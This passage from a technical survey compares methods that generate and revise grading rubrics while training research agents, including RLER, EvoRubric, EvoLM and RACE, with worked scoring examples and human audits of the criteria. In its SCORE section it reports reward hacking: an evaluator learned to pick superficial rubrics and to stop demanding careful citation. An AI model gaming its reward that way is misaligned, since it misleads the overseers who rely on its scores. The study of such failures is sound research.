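The following example shows how the deletion rule works. P is a persistent criterion, and the other three are evolving. F requires a finding that one rollout retrieved but no report mentions, and N concerns a fault that appears only in the third report.

| Criterion | Weight | Report 1 | Report 2 | Report 3 | Report 4 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
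| P | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.415 |
| F | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| N | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.433 |
| Total score | | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.33 | |

The positive weights sum to 3, so the third report, for example, scores (1 − 1) / 3 = 0. The advantages are about +1.18, +0.51, −1.52 and −0.17. They depend only on A and N, because every report gets the same score on P and on F.

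The software then deletes F, even if F covers a retraction that every report on the subject should mention. P also has a standard deviation of zero but stays because it is persistent. N ranks above A, so N would get the last of the five places if only one were left. A criterion's standard deviation measures how much its scores varied across the reports the agent has just written, not how much the criterion matters to a reader. The rule uses this variation as a sign that the criterion will be useful in a later update.

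F is unlikely to get into the rubric, since the generator's instructions exclude criteria that apply equally to all the reports. If it did, keeping it would not harm the current update. Its one small effect would be to raise the denominator from 2 to 3. Without F, the scores would be 1, 0.75, 0 and 0.5, and the gaps between them would be 50% wider. If the rubric were the only reward, the advantages would be the same with or without F. With the auxiliary rewards included, a criterion that nobody meets slightly increases the influence of citations and formatting.

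The ranking also disfavors rare discoveries. In a group of eight reports, a criterion that four reports meet has a standard deviation of 0.5, the highest possible, while one that a single report meets has a standard deviation of 0.33. A criterion that rewards finding an important study can therefore lose its place to several ordinary criteria that about half the reports meet, if only one rollout found the study. That rollout's report still gets credit for the study in the current update, which comes before the ranking.

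The rule doesn't check whether the criteria are consistent with one another. Suppose one criterion rewards recommending a helmet law, another rewards advising against one, and the reports are evenly split. Both criteria have the maximum standard deviation, so the rule keeps both, but together they add one point to every report and have no effect. Two criteria that describe the same quality in different words would also rank equally, and that quality would count twice. Shao and colleagues mention merging criteria, but their algorithm has no merging step, so avoiding duplicates depends on the generator following its instructions.

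Many criteria don't distinguish between the reports. *RuACT* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions without search and examined about 123,000 cases, each pairing one criterion with one group of answers. All the answers met the criterion in 35.7% of cases and none did in 25.2%, so in about three cases in five the criterion had no effect on the update. This share stayed between 59% and 61% at every reported checkpoint of the 200-step run, so most of the rubric was already inactive early in that run. A three-level scale like DR Tulu's would probably produce fewer exact ties.

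A criterion can also separate answers for the wrong reason. Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence*, using tasks such as recognizing humor or intent, which have known answers and involve no search. For each pair of different answers, their method writes tests for evidence in the source material that would favor one over the other. Differences between correct and incorrect answers accounted for a larger share of the variation in its rewards than in those of the rubric methods they compared. RLER, one of the baselines, scored within a point of fixed rubrics on all four benchmarks, but these tasks give it no search results to draw on, so they test only part of the method.

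### Faults that disappear and return

If no report contains fault N the next time the question comes up, the scores on N's criterion have a standard deviation of zero and the software deletes the criterion. The fault may come back hundreds of steps later. The generator reads each new group before the judge scores it, so it can rewrite the criterion in time to penalize the first reports that show the fault. But it must first detect the fault again, with no reminder in the rubric. If all eight reports have the fault, even a perfectly written criterion has no effect.

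In the one-question trial on retrieval-augmented generation, described earlier, a new negative criterion made stray Python code rarer than it was under a fixed rubric. The trial suited the method unusually well because it trained on the same request repeatedly, so the generator could receive new responses to that request at every step instead of once every few hundred steps. The trial is weak evidence on whether a fault returns after the software deletes the criterion that penalizes it.

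DR Tulu's citation reward provides a hint about that, although it is not part of the rubric. Shao and colleagues turned the reward off after 650 steps because it had stopped improving performance and its many judge calls slowed training. Citation quality later dropped, though other changes during the run could have caused this. The researchers had to notice the drop and turn the reward back on, which they did from step 3,350 to step 4,000.

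### Comparing answers in pairs

Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues published a related method, OnlineRubrics, in October 2025, a month before DR Tulu first appeared. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct without search on general requests and on expert questions in physics, chemistry, biology and mathematics. People wrote the starting rubrics, which had about 10 criteria per general request and 18 per expert question.

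The researchers give an example question about how to test for carbon dioxide. The rubric awards 9 points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. One answer mentions this and adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide. The researchers consider this addition useful, although sulfur dioxide also turns limewater milky. Another answer mentions the limewater and adds a detail about solubility in acid, which they consider unnecessary. Both answers get full marks, so the rubric neither rewards the first addition nor discourages the second.

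OnlineRubrics looks for such differences by comparing pairs of answers, one from the current policy and one from a control model, which is either the model before training or the policy from the previous step. OpenAI's o3-mini lists the meaningful differences and turns them into criteria, each with a whole-number weight set in proportion to the existing weights. (RLER's generator returns no weights.) After eight comparisons, a model removes duplicates, leaving about eight new criteria. The judge then scores the answers on both the new criteria and the original rubric.

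The extractor must base every criterion on one of the two answers, not on its own knowledge, so it can't require a fact that both answers lack. RLER's generator could find that fact in the search results. But comparison with the original model can reveal a habit that every current answer has picked up. Earlier research had found, for example, that models trained on rubrics learned to praise their own advice as highly relevant. The only reports given to RLER's generator are current ones, so it might miss such a habit. Even after the habit is noticed, a criterion against it has no effect while every scored answer shares it.

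The two methods also differ in which criteria they keep between steps. OnlineRubrics starts each step with an empty set of new criteria, so it needs no deletion rule, but it must find useful criteria again each time.

Rezaei and colleagues give a mathematical argument for adding criteria. Suppose the true quality of an answer is a weighted sum over all the criteria that matter, of which the rubric contains only some. Let *g* be the update direction under the true reward, *ĝ* the direction under the incomplete rubric, and *w*<sub>I</sub> the weights of the missing criteria. Then

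$$\lVert g-\hat g\rVert_2\le\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\rVert^2\right]}\;\lVert w_I\rVert_1$$

The gap between the two directions comes only from the missing part of the reward. Each missing criterion scores 0 or 1, so that part is at most the sum of the absolute values of the missing criteria's weights, which is the last term. The square root measures how strongly the policy's probabilities respond to a change in its parameters. Adding a true criterion to the rubric shrinks the last term and so lowers the limit on the error.

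The argument assumes that each added criterion belongs to the true list and has the right weight. A criterion based on a misreading adds an error that the formula leaves out. A lower limit also doesn't guarantee a smaller error in any particular update. Rezaei and colleagues report improvements of up to 8% over the fixed human-written rubrics.

### Keeping a criterion instead of deleting it

Later methods distinguish criteria that every response meets from criteria that no response meets. *RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained models to write video scripts, a task that doesn't involve search. It replaces a criterion only when every script in the group gets full marks on it. It keeps criteria on which every script does badly, since these may point to a requirement still to be met. In the example above, this rule would replace P and keep F, the opposite of what RLER does.

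A replacement carries the same maximum mark as the criterion it replaces, so the scale of the reward doesn't change. The judge applies it to the same scripts before the update. Replacements worked best when they gave full marks for avoiding a flaw seen in the current scripts. This seems to conflict with Li and colleagues' finding that negative criteria hurt training, but their criteria were written in advance and their judge was often wrong about faults, whereas the flaws here had just occurred in real scripts.

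Tian and colleagues adapted RLER to script writing and found that it averaged 70.4, below the 72.0 of a fixed rubric for each request. The best version of their own method reached 75.8. They argue that selecting criteria by variation can remove ones that are still useful. The comparison is a reason for caution about the deletion rule, but it comes from the developers of a competing method, and script writing gives RLER no retrieved evidence to use.

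*RuACT* uses both kinds of inactive criterion. When every answer meets a criterion, a model breaks it into narrower ones and keeps up to three that separate the current answers. The original criterion keeps half of its weight and the narrower ones share the rest. If P had one narrower criterion that only the first two reports met, those reports would get 1 for P and the others 0.5. For 71% of the criteria that every answer had met, an independent judge still found differences in quality that could be rewarded.

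When no answer meets a criterion, the method shows that criterion to a frozen copy of the policy. In a test on medical questions, this raised the share of answers meeting such criteria from 1.1% to 91.3%. Sampling more answers was much less effective, since even 64 attempts per question produced at least one that met the criterion in only 21% of cases. So the model could usually meet these criteria but almost never did unless it was told about them.

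If the answer written with this hint scores higher than every ordinary answer, the policy learns from the frozen copy. The software goes through the best ordinary answer word by word and compares the probabilities that the policy and the copy give to the next word. It then moves the policy's probabilities towards the copy's, although only the copy sees the hint.

After 200 steps of this training, 42.9% of the criteria that none of eight answers had met at the start were met by at least one of eight, compared with 35.0% after ordinary GRPO. RLER would have deleted these criteria because their standard deviation was zero at the start, but about a third of them became useful later under ordinary GRPO, though some of this is luck in sampling.

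The hint might work less well for a research agent. If the hint states a finding, the agent could learn to assert it from memory without searching for it. A hint about where to look would be safer, but a criterion such as "reports that the trial was retracted" contains the answer.

*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), a method for tasks without checkable answers, introduces criteria one at a time and weights them to keep the model from getting worse at what it has already learned. The newest criterion gets half the total weight and the earlier ones share the other half equally, so the fifth criterion would have a weight of 0.5 and the first four 0.125 each. The judge compares answers in pairs on each criterion, so it can still prefer one of two answers that would both pass a yes-or-no check. But it may also find a meaningless difference between two equally good answers.

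A model can also choose which criteria to delete, in place of a calculation. *DRACO* (2026) trains agents on long tasks that they carry out by writing code. It prompts a model to estimate how every rollout would score on each candidate criterion and to drop criteria that don't separate the rollouts. The model must also drop basic requirements that nearly every competent rollout meets, such as using only permitted tools, and return at most 24 criteria. A model can recognize duplicate or vague criteria, which a standard deviation can't, but its estimates may be wrong. Dropping the basic requirements also means that the rubric won't penalize an agent that later starts to break them.

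### Other research agents in 2026

*LegalEvolver* (2026) revises the criteria used to assess an agent's search queries while the agent trains. The agent predicts legal judgments rather than writing long reports. Training alternates between two stages. In the first, the policy learns under fixed criteria. In the second, *LegalEvolver* collects new search attempts from the improved policy, builds pairs of better and worse queries from them, and uses the pairs to refine the criteria.

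Holding the criteria fixed during each policy update makes scores within a round comparable. In RLER, by contrast, a report's score can fall simply because the generator has added a criterion that the report doesn't meet. The disadvantage of fixed criteria is that a fault that appears early in a round goes unpenalized until the next revision. RLER has a similar delay if the generator misses the fault the first time and the question comes up only once every five days, as in DR Tulu's run.

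Other recent work on research agents focuses on different parts of the training. The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) cites DR Tulu's evolving rubrics as a precedent and discusses how to match questions with rubrics when building training data. *Dr.Credit* addresses the problem that GRPO gives every search and sentence in a rollout the same advantage. *When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026) applies revised criteria to an agent's harness, the software around the model, and prioritizes weaknesses that the latest harness has not fixed.

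RLER can change the criteria during training, but the generator that writes them and the judge that applies them are fixed models, so the generator does not get better at writing criteria. Two papers from June 2026 train more of the system. *Self-Evolving Deep Research via Joint Generation and Evaluation* (2026) trains the evaluator alongside the research agent, and *Hybrid Open-Ended Tri-Evolution Makes Better Deep Researcher* (2026) also trains the model that proposes the questions.

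## Training the model that writes the criteria

RLER's rubric generator does not improve during training, but developers can train one with GRPO, just as they train a model to write reports. The generator writes several rubrics for the same question, each rubric gets a score, and GRPO makes the high-scoring ones more probable.

Choosing that score is the hard part. The marks that reports earn under a rubric are unsuitable, because a generator could raise them by writing criteria that every report already meets. According to *Co-ReAct* (2026), a paper on guiding search agents, the DecoEvo method trains a solver and a rubric generator together but keeps the generator's updates separate from the solver's total score.

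Mei and colleagues let their agent write the rubrics for its own next round but rewarded it only for its answers. Its rubrics could therefore improve only if practice at answering also made it better at writing criteria. Other researchers reward the criteria directly. Their methods differ mainly in the evidence they use, which may be a known answer, a preference label, agreement between rubrics or a comparison with the model's own earlier work.

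### Evidence from outside the model

In RLCER (Sheng et al., 2026), a method for tasks such as mathematics, one model solves the problems and also writes criteria for the reasoning. The method uses known answers to select the criteria whose scores correlate with a correct final answer. Suppose the model gets four of eight attempts at a problem right. If three right attempts and one wrong attempt meet a criterion, its correlation with correctness is 0.5. If two right and two wrong attempts meet another criterion, its correlation is zero. RLER would rank the two criteria equally, because four of the eight attempts meet each one.

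A research question has no answer key, so RLCER can't be applied to it directly. RLCER also needs more judge calls than a single shared rubric. Li, Xin and colleagues (2026) calculate in *EvoLM* that it writes a rubric for each of the eight attempts and needs 64 judge calls per question, while a shared rubric needs eight. Across twelve benchmarks, their policy trained with RLCER averaged 66.7, slightly below the 67.5 of a policy trained with rubrics from an untrained Qwen3-8B. However, the RLCER training used only mathematics problems, and most of the benchmarks test other skills.

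Rubric-ARM, from Xu and colleagues (2026), learns from pairs of answers labeled to show which is better. It alternates between training the rubric generator and training the judge so that together they recover the labels. On RewardBench 2, a test of picking the better answer, Rubric-ARM scored 56.1 and the untrained Qwen3-8B generator scored 26.2. Yet when Li and colleagues trained a policy with each, both policies averaged 67.5. Lv and colleagues (2026) also learn rubrics from human preferences, but for research reports.

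In RLAC, a 2025 method from Wu and colleagues, a critic looks for a single failure in an answer and an external validator checks it. For a research agent, the validator might open a cited page to see whether it supports the claim. This check keeps an invented fault from counting against the answer, but the method does not examine the answer's other faults. EvoRubrics, from Ding and colleagues (2026), is distinct from the EvoRubric described below. It sets the policy and the generator against each other at every training step. According to Chen and colleagues, it relies on repeated calls to an external model.

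*ARCO* (2026) trains agents that act over several steps, and it uses the final outcome to train a rubric model that scores each step. Training penalizes the rubric model if the step scores don't add up to the outcome. For example, a successful three-step attempt worth 1 could receive scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, or 0, 0 and 1. Both sets fit the outcome equally well, so a single attempt can't show which step deserved the credit. The method also keeps the rubrics close to the language they started with. Otherwise, the rubric model could produce scores that add up correctly while its criteria turned into meaningless text.

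### EvoRubric and agreement between rubrics

In *EvoRubric*, Guan, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to reward criteria without an answer key or preference labels. They trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, without search, on medical questions, writing tasks and scientific questions. In each run, one model learned to write both the answers and the criteria.

For each question, the model writes eight answers. It then reads them along with the existing rubric and writes four new sets of criteria, each with at most ten. A frozen copy of the starting model screens every criterion for faults such as a factual error, a requirement that nobody could check, or a repeat of an existing criterion. A larger frozen model, GPT-OSS-120B, serves as the judge and marks all eight answers on the criteria that pass. The generator's reward for a set is then

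$$R_{\text{gen}}=\tilde\rho+r_{\text{meta}}+r_{\text{disc}}-p_{\text{num}}-p_{\text{len}}$$

The term *r*<sub>meta</sub> is the share of the proposed criteria that pass the screen. The term *r*<sub>disc</sub> is the share of the surviving criteria on which the answers differ, multiplied by *r*<sub>meta</sub>. The first term, *ρ̃*, measures how far the set agrees with the other sets, counting negative agreement as zero, and is also multiplied by *r*<sub>meta</sub>. The last two terms penalize a set for having more than ten criteria or very long text. A smaller penalty applies when most of the criteria carry the same weight, and a set that the software can't read gets −2.

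The method measures agreement by leaving out one set of criteria, averaging each answer's scores from the other sets, and correlating those averages with the scores from the omitted set. A simplified example uses the earlier question about stroke prevention, with four answers and three sets. Answer 1 recommends overlapping warfarin with the newer drug, and answer 4 recommends the standard direct switch. Sets A and B mistakenly favor the overlap.

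| Set | Scores for answers 1 to 4 | Average scores from the other two sets | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.60, 0.40, 0.50, 0.30 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.9, 0.5, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.55, 0.45, 0.45, 0.35 | 1.00 |
| C | 0.3, 0.3, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.85, 0.55, 0.45, 0.15 | −0.80 |

For set A, the deviations from the mean are 0.3, 0.1, −0.1 and −0.3. For the other two sets together, they are 0.15, −0.05, 0.05 and −0.15. The products of the paired deviations sum to 0.08. The squared deviations sum to 0.2 and 0.05, and the square root of their product is 0.1, so the correlation is 0.08 / 0.1, or 0.80.

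Suppose every criterion passes the screen. Four-fifths of the criteria in A and B separate the answers, and all of those in C do. The rewards are then 1 + 0.8 + 0.8 = 2.6 for A, 1 + 0.8 + 1 = 2.8 for B, and 1 + 1 + 0 = 2.0 for C. The advantages are about +0.39, +0.98 and −1.37, so training makes the model less likely to write C, the only set that favors standard practice. The method also leaves C out when it scores the answers, because it ignores any set whose agreement is 0.2 or lower.

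After scoring, EvoRubric adds the criteria from the set with the highest agreement to that question's store, which holds up to ten. It drops a criterion once every answer satisfies it, but keeps one that no answer satisfies until newer criteria replace it. RLER would delete both kinds. EvoRubric would have kept criterion F from the earlier example, which required a finding that no report mentioned.

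Guan and colleagues removed one part of the method at a time and retrained the 8B model on medical questions. Each figure is an average over three runs.

| Version | HealthBench | LLMEval-Med |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.2 | 49.3 |
| Full method | 45.1 | 53.8 |
| No training on the generator's reward | 41.6 | 49.9 |
| No reward for separating answers | 38.9 | 51.1 |
| No agreement reward | 40.8 | 50.2 |
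| No store of earlier criteria | 42.3 | 52.4 |
| No screening for validity | 43.1 | 47.8 |

Mei and colleagues hoped that a model would write better criteria as it learned to write better answers. The third row shows the results when the model still wrote the criteria but was trained only on the rewards for its answers. Scores fell by nearly four points on both benchmarks, so rewarding the criteria directly helped. The drop is much larger than the variation between runs of the full method, which had a standard deviation of less than one point.

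The method's results are less favorable on LLMEval-Med. A fixed rubric scored 53.0, only 0.8 below the full method and above every version of the method with a part removed.

### Why agreement is not correctness

In EvoRubric, one model generates all the sets from the same question and the same answers, so the sets can share mistakes. If their mistakes were independent, agreement would be good evidence, because the other sets would probably outvote one that was wrong about an answer. But if the model has wrongly learned that warfarin should overlap with the newer drug, most of its sets will probably favor the overlap, and sampling more of them won't correct the mistake. The screening model started with the same error and might pass the false criterion too. Guan and colleagues note that consensus "does not establish correctness".

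The paper's experiment supports this. The version without screening still rewarded agreement and used it to choose which criteria to store. At the end of training, people with experience of medical rubrics judged 75 of its 192 stored criteria invalid, including 30 that conflicted with the facts. With screening, they judged 8 of 157 invalid. The unscreened version also scored lower on LLMEval-Med than the model had before training.

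Rewarding agreement can fail in a different way on research tasks. *Self-Evolving Deep Research via Joint Generation and Evaluation* describes SCORE, in which one model acts as both report writer and evaluator. The evaluator chooses dimensions to assess from a list and weights each one. The writer receives these choices, searches, and writes eight reports. The evaluator scores the reports, and those scores train the writer. The evaluator's reward for its choice of dimensions is the average agreement between the reports' conclusions.

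The paper presents agreement among reports as a sign of stability and does not claim that it measures correctness. But a rubric can easily make eight reports agree by requiring little that could vary between them. When the researchers froze the writer and trained only the evaluator, the share of valid citations fell sharply. They attribute this to reward hacking, saying the evaluator learned to choose superficial rubrics that produced similar reports and to avoid demanding careful citation, which varies more between attempts.

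Training both roles together avoided this collapse. With one of the two agent programs tested, the share of valid citations rose from 36.1% to 66.2% for a model based on Qwen2.5-7B. The overall quality score rose from 32.0 to 35.9, but ordinary preference training reached the same score. GPT-5.2 adjusted the evaluator's options every five steps during training and also graded the final reports, so some of the gain may reflect GPT-5.2's preferences. The method was also sensitive to the number of reports per question, with no meaningful improvement in reward at three and model collapse at ten.

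*Co-ReAct* also trains a rubric writer for search agents, but it leaves the agent unchanged. The rubrics guide each step while the agent works, rather than serving as a training reward for its reports.

### EvoLM and the model's earlier answers

EvoLM rewards a rubric for leading the judge to prefer the better of two answers. Qwen3-8B writes both the answers and the rubrics, and a frozen Qwen3-1.7B judges the answers. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on about 271,000 general requests without search. The model learns to write answers for 50 steps while its rubric writing stays fixed, then learns to write rubrics for the next 50, and the cycle repeats.

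In a rubric phase, the model writes eight rubrics for a question, and the judge uses each to score the same two answers. The reward for a rubric *r* is

$$R(r)=0.7\,\big(J(r,a^+)-J(r,a^-)\big)+0.3\,F(r)$$

where *a*<sup>+</sup> is the answer assumed to be better, *a*<sup>−</sup> the other answer, *J* the judge's score between 0 and 1, and *F* is 1 if the rubric has the required format and 0 otherwise. A well-formed rubric that leads to scores of 0.8 and 0.5 earns 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3, or 0.51. If both answers get 0.6, the rubric earns 0.30, and if the scores are reversed, it earns 0.09. The format term matters in practice. When Li and colleagues left out both the format term and the score gap, and rewarded only a correct ordering, the share of well-formed rubrics fell from over 85% to 23%.

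Unlike RLER's, this generator is given only the question when it writes criteria, so it has to learn which qualities usually distinguish answers to that kind of question.

The reward depends on knowing which answer is better, and Li and colleagues construct the pairs in three ways without asking anyone:

- **Temporal contrast** pairs a current answer with one the model wrote 20 to 100 steps earlier, and treats the current one as better.
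- **Inferred question** starts with an answer and has the model guess what question it addresses. The model then answers the guessed question, and the method treats this second answer as worse. A good answer on how helmet laws affect cycling might lead to the guess "How popular is cycling?", and an answer to that would miss the point of the original question.
- **Rubric-conditioned** pairs an answer written with the rubric in view with one written without it, and treats the first as better.

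All three methods can mislabel a pair. Temporal contrast assumes that training has improved the model. If training has mainly made the answers longer, a criterion that favors length will earn a high reward, and the next policy phase will train the model to write even longer answers. The rubric-conditioned method can show that the model is able to follow a rubric, but it would also reward a rubric with pointless requirements.

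The paper's method section describes the default as a mix of all three methods, but its ablation tables label temporal contrast alone as the main run. That run averaged 69.3 on the twelve benchmarks. Each of the other two methods alone averaged 68.6, and all three together averaged 67.8. Training the rubric generator first, then freezing it while the policy trained, gave 68.3 at best, so alternating between training the two added about a point. A one-point difference means little here, because changing the size of the judge moved the average up or down by as much as three points, with no consistent pattern.

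EvoLM's lead over rubrics from the untrained Qwen3-8B comes entirely from two coding tests, where scores rose from 73.7 to 86.2 and from 58.4 to 68.5. The average of the other ten benchmarks fell slightly. On AlpacaEval, the only test of open-ended writing, the score fell from 45.9 to 42.2.

The trained generator's rubrics suggest why it did best where answers are easy to check. For a question about the largest area of a rectangle with a perimeter of 48, it puts 80% of the weight on one criterion, that the answer is 144, so a small judge only has to look for that number. Li and colleagues describe this as a strategy the generator learned, but their prompt already includes an instruction to state the answer for such questions and a suggested weight of 0.8.

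This works when the generator can solve the problem itself. A generator that doesn't search may not know the findings a research report should contain. But when Li and colleagues used EvoLM's rubrics to rank pairs of DR Tulu's reports, the rankings matched those from expert rubrics 58.4% of the time on HealthBench and 59.3% on ResearchQA. With the same small judge, rankings from GPT-4.1's rubrics matched the expert ones 52.5% and 51.0% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

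### RACE and training the rubric when it fails

EvoLM switches roles every 50 steps, whether or not the rubrics need work. RACE, by Chen and colleagues, uses the same pair of models, also without search, but decides what to train based on the scores. When a group's scores barely differ, the answers may be nearly identical, or the rubric may be missing real differences between them.

RACE first flags a group if the standard deviation of its scores is at most 0.03 or if at least 70% of the pairs of answers tie. The software adjusts these starting thresholds during training. RACE then measures how similar the flagged group's answers are in wording and, with a separate model, in meaning. If they are similar in both, RACE discards the group. Otherwise, it attributes the close scores to the rubric and saves the highest- and lowest-scoring answers for training the generator. Unflagged groups update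 the policy as usual.

Training switches to a rubric phase when about 40% of recent groups have scores that are both high and close together. The model returns to writing answers when the average rubric reward stops improving. The software's target is about 25 policy steps and 12 rubric steps per cycle, but the actual lengths depend on the scores.

During a rubric phase, the judge applies each new rubric to a saved pair. Let *m* be the new score of the answer that had scored higher minus the new score of the other, and *m*<sub>old</sub> the gap under the old rubric. The reward is

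$$R=\mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{m}{\max(|m_{\text{old}}|,\,0.05)},\,-1,\,1\right)$$

where clip limits the result to the range from −1 to 1. The old rubric therefore decides which answer counts as better, even though RACE saved the pair because that rubric had failed.

Suppose the old rubric wrongly ranked the answer recommending the warfarin overlap above the one recommending a direct switch, with scores of 0.82 and 0.80. A new rubric that scores them 0.85 and 0.75 widens the gap to 0.10. Dividing that gap by 0.05 gives 2, which the clip reduces to 1, the highest possible reward. A rubric that corrects the mistake by reversing the new scores gets −1, the lowest. So the reward favors rubrics that keep the old ordering and widen the gap, whether or not the ordering is right.

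If the two answers tied exactly, a fixed rule decides which counts as better, so their order is arbitrary. This is probably a smaller problem than consistent bias in the old rubrics. Only 5.2% of the saved pairs that Chen and colleagues analyzed had old scores less than 0.025 apart, and arbitrary errors should partly cancel out over many pairs. Consistent bias would not, because every affected pair pushes the generator in the same direction.

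There is indirect evidence that inherited errors don't dominate. On RewardBench 2, where the correct ordering comes from outside the model, RACE's rubrics scored 49.2 and EvoLM's 46.0. These scores are averages over many kinds of question, so a rubric can improve on most of them while keeping a mistaken preference on one. Chen and colleagues don't report checking the saved orderings against human judgments or correct answers. Having people order a few hundred of the pairs would show how often the generator trains on a mistake.

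RACE's policy averaged 73.0 on eight benchmarks, compared with 71.3 for EvoLM. The average fell to 71.3 when RACE kept its routing but switched on a fixed schedule, and to 70.8 when it updated the policy on every group, so the routing and the switching rule both seem to matter. The lead also depends on the settings. Nearly all of it disappeared when RACE aimed for either shorter phases or fewer discarded groups, which lowered the average to 71.4. All eight benchmarks have checkable answers, so these scores are weak evidence of how well RACE would work on long reports.

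In the table below, "outside evidence" means information that doesn't come from the models' own judgments. SCORE is the only listed method that trains a model to choose criteria on a task with search.

| Method | Trained | Frozen | Outside evidence | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLER | Policy | Generator and judge | Documents the agent retrieves | Yes |
| RLCER | One model for answers and criteria | Judge | Correct final answers | No |
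| Rubric-ARM | Generator and judge | Both, once the policy starts training | Preference labels | No |
| EvoRubric | One model for answers and criteria | Screening model and judge | None | No |
| SCORE | One model for reports and evaluation | GPT-5.2, which adjusts the evaluator's options | Documents the model retrieves | Yes |
| EvoLM | One model for answers and criteria | Judge | None; newer answers count as better | No |
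| RACE | One model for answers and criteria | Judge | None; the old rubric orders the answers | No |

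## Checking whether the generated criteria are any good

A policy's benchmark scores are only indirect evidence about the criteria it was trained on, because the scores also depend on the judge, the training questions and the length of the run. Researchers can instead check the criteria directly. Each criterion should be true, specific, relevant to the request and distinct from the others in the rubric, and it should score some of the policy's current reports higher than others. The rubric as a whole should cover what an expert would look for.

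The invented criteria below are for the earlier question about how researchers test AI systems that give medical advice.

| Invented criterion | Fault |
|---|---|
| States that HealthBench consists of 500 clinical conversations | False, since there are 5,000 |
| Discusses benchmarks | Too vague to judge consistently |
| Names a medical benchmark, alongside a second criterion, "mentions a test set for medical AI" | Counts the same content twice |
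| Presents the findings in a table | The user didn't ask for a table |
| Mentions AI | Every report will meet it |

An expert might add that the rubric has nothing about tests with real patients.

### Specific facts and true ones

Shao and colleagues used a model with search access to check whether each of DR Tulu's criteria stated a concrete fact and whether the facts were right.

| Rubric | Share of criteria stating a concrete fact | Factuality |
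|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 0.22 | 0.94 |
| Initial search-based | 0.56 | 0.97 |
| Evolving | 0.52 | 1.00 |

Searching before writing the criteria more than doubled the share that state a fact, and the evolving criteria were about as specific as the initial ones. This measure slightly underrates closed-book rubrics, because a criterion such as "names at least two medical benchmarks and explains who wrote the criteria for each" states no fact but is easy for a judge to check. It also counts a trivial fact, such as the month a benchmark came out, the same as a central one.

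The factuality scores are harder to interpret because the audit did not penalize claims that the checker couldn't verify. A score of 1.00 means the checker found no false claims in the evolving criteria, but some claims may be unconfirmed. The checker can also repeat the generator's mistakes if both rely on the same web page. In the earlier warfarin case, for example, a second search could return the same unreliable pages.

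More specific rubrics also have more chances to be wrong. If the factuality score is the share of fact-stating criteria that are true, about 1.3 of every 100 closed-book criteria contain a false fact, compared with 1.7 of every 100 initial search-based criteria. The search-based rubrics have a lower error rate among criteria that state facts, but they have so many more of these criteria that the number of false ones per 100 is about the same.

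### What human auditors found

People can catch errors that a searching model misses, but they can read far fewer criteria. Guan and colleagues had three annotators with experience of medical rubrics audit the criteria that EvoRubric had stored for 20 prompts from a medical task that doesn't involve search. The annotators decided by majority vote whether each criterion was valid. The table shows the number of errors at the end of training, with and without the frozen model that screens new criteria.

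| Error | 8B, screened (157 criteria) | 14B, screened (139 criteria) | 8B, unscreened (192 criteria) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicts with the facts | 4 | 3 | 30 |
| Repeats a starting criterion | 2 | 1 | 15 |
| Requires an irrelevant style | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Rewards length for its own sake | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Can't be checked | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Is trivial | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| All invalid criteria | 8 (5.1%) | 6 (4.3%) | 75 (39.1%) |

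The screening prompt gives examples of some of these errors. A requirement to use a table is a style error if the format doesn't affect clinical accuracy, and "consult a doctor" is trivial unless the case makes it especially important. A criterion that requires a patient to test the pH of an ointment at home can't be checked.

The share of invalid criteria grew during training. In the screened 8B run, it rose from 1% (2 of 185 stored criteria) after the first pass through the training data to 5% (8 of 157) after the fourth. Without screening, it rose from 12% to 39%. EvoRubric removes a criterion when every answer satisfies it, so a false criterion that good answers fail can stay in the store until newer ones replace it.

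The screening model agreed with the annotators on only 78.5% of its decisions in the 8B run and 81.2% in the 14B run. These figures combine two kinds of error, accepting invalid criteria and rejecting valid ones. Accepting an invalid criterion does more harm, but when a valid one is rejected, the policy gets no credit for meeting it.

Redundancy was a bigger problem than the error table shows, because the table counts only criteria that repeat the starting rubric. The annotators also counted the valid stored criteria that covered something missing from both the starting rubric and the other stored criteria. In the screened 8B run, 118 of the 157 stored criteria qualified. Of the rest, 8 were invalid and 31 were valid but added nothing new. The share that qualified fell from 89% after the first pass to 75% by the fourth.

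A low error rate among the criteria did not clearly make the answers more accurate. The same annotators compared EvoRubric's answers to 50 medical prompts with those of a policy whose evolving criteria came from an untrained generator of the same size, without knowing which policy had written which answer. They judged EvoRubric's answers better overall in 42% of comparisons, tied in 30% and worse in 28%. On factual correctness alone, they judged EvoRubric's answers better in 40% and worse in 38%.

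### Better-looking criteria and a weaker signal

A model can also compare whole rubrics, which is much cheaper than a human audit. Guan and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 compare rubrics from the trained and untrained generators for 100 medical questions, based on how professional, detailed and discriminating they were. It chose the trained generator's rubric in 72% of cases. But a rubric that looks discriminating may still give every answer the same score.

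Chen and colleagues tracked both properties in the run with the 44% tie rate described earlier. In that run, one model without search alternated on a fixed schedule between writing answers and writing criteria. They counted a rubric as well formed if it was valid JSON, a format that software can read. They counted a criterion as a bare label if it had 40 characters or fewer. They counted a rubric as redundant if Gemini 3.5 Flash found that meeting one of its criteria largely implied meeting another.

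| Measure | Step 200 | Step 400 | Step 600 | Step 800 | Step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-formed rubrics | 70% | 87% | 99% | 95% | 82% |
| Criteria that are bare labels | 9% | 4% | 5% | 10% | 12% |
| Redundant rubrics | 28% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 23% |
| Groups with identical rewards | 32% | 27% | 27% | 29% | 44% |

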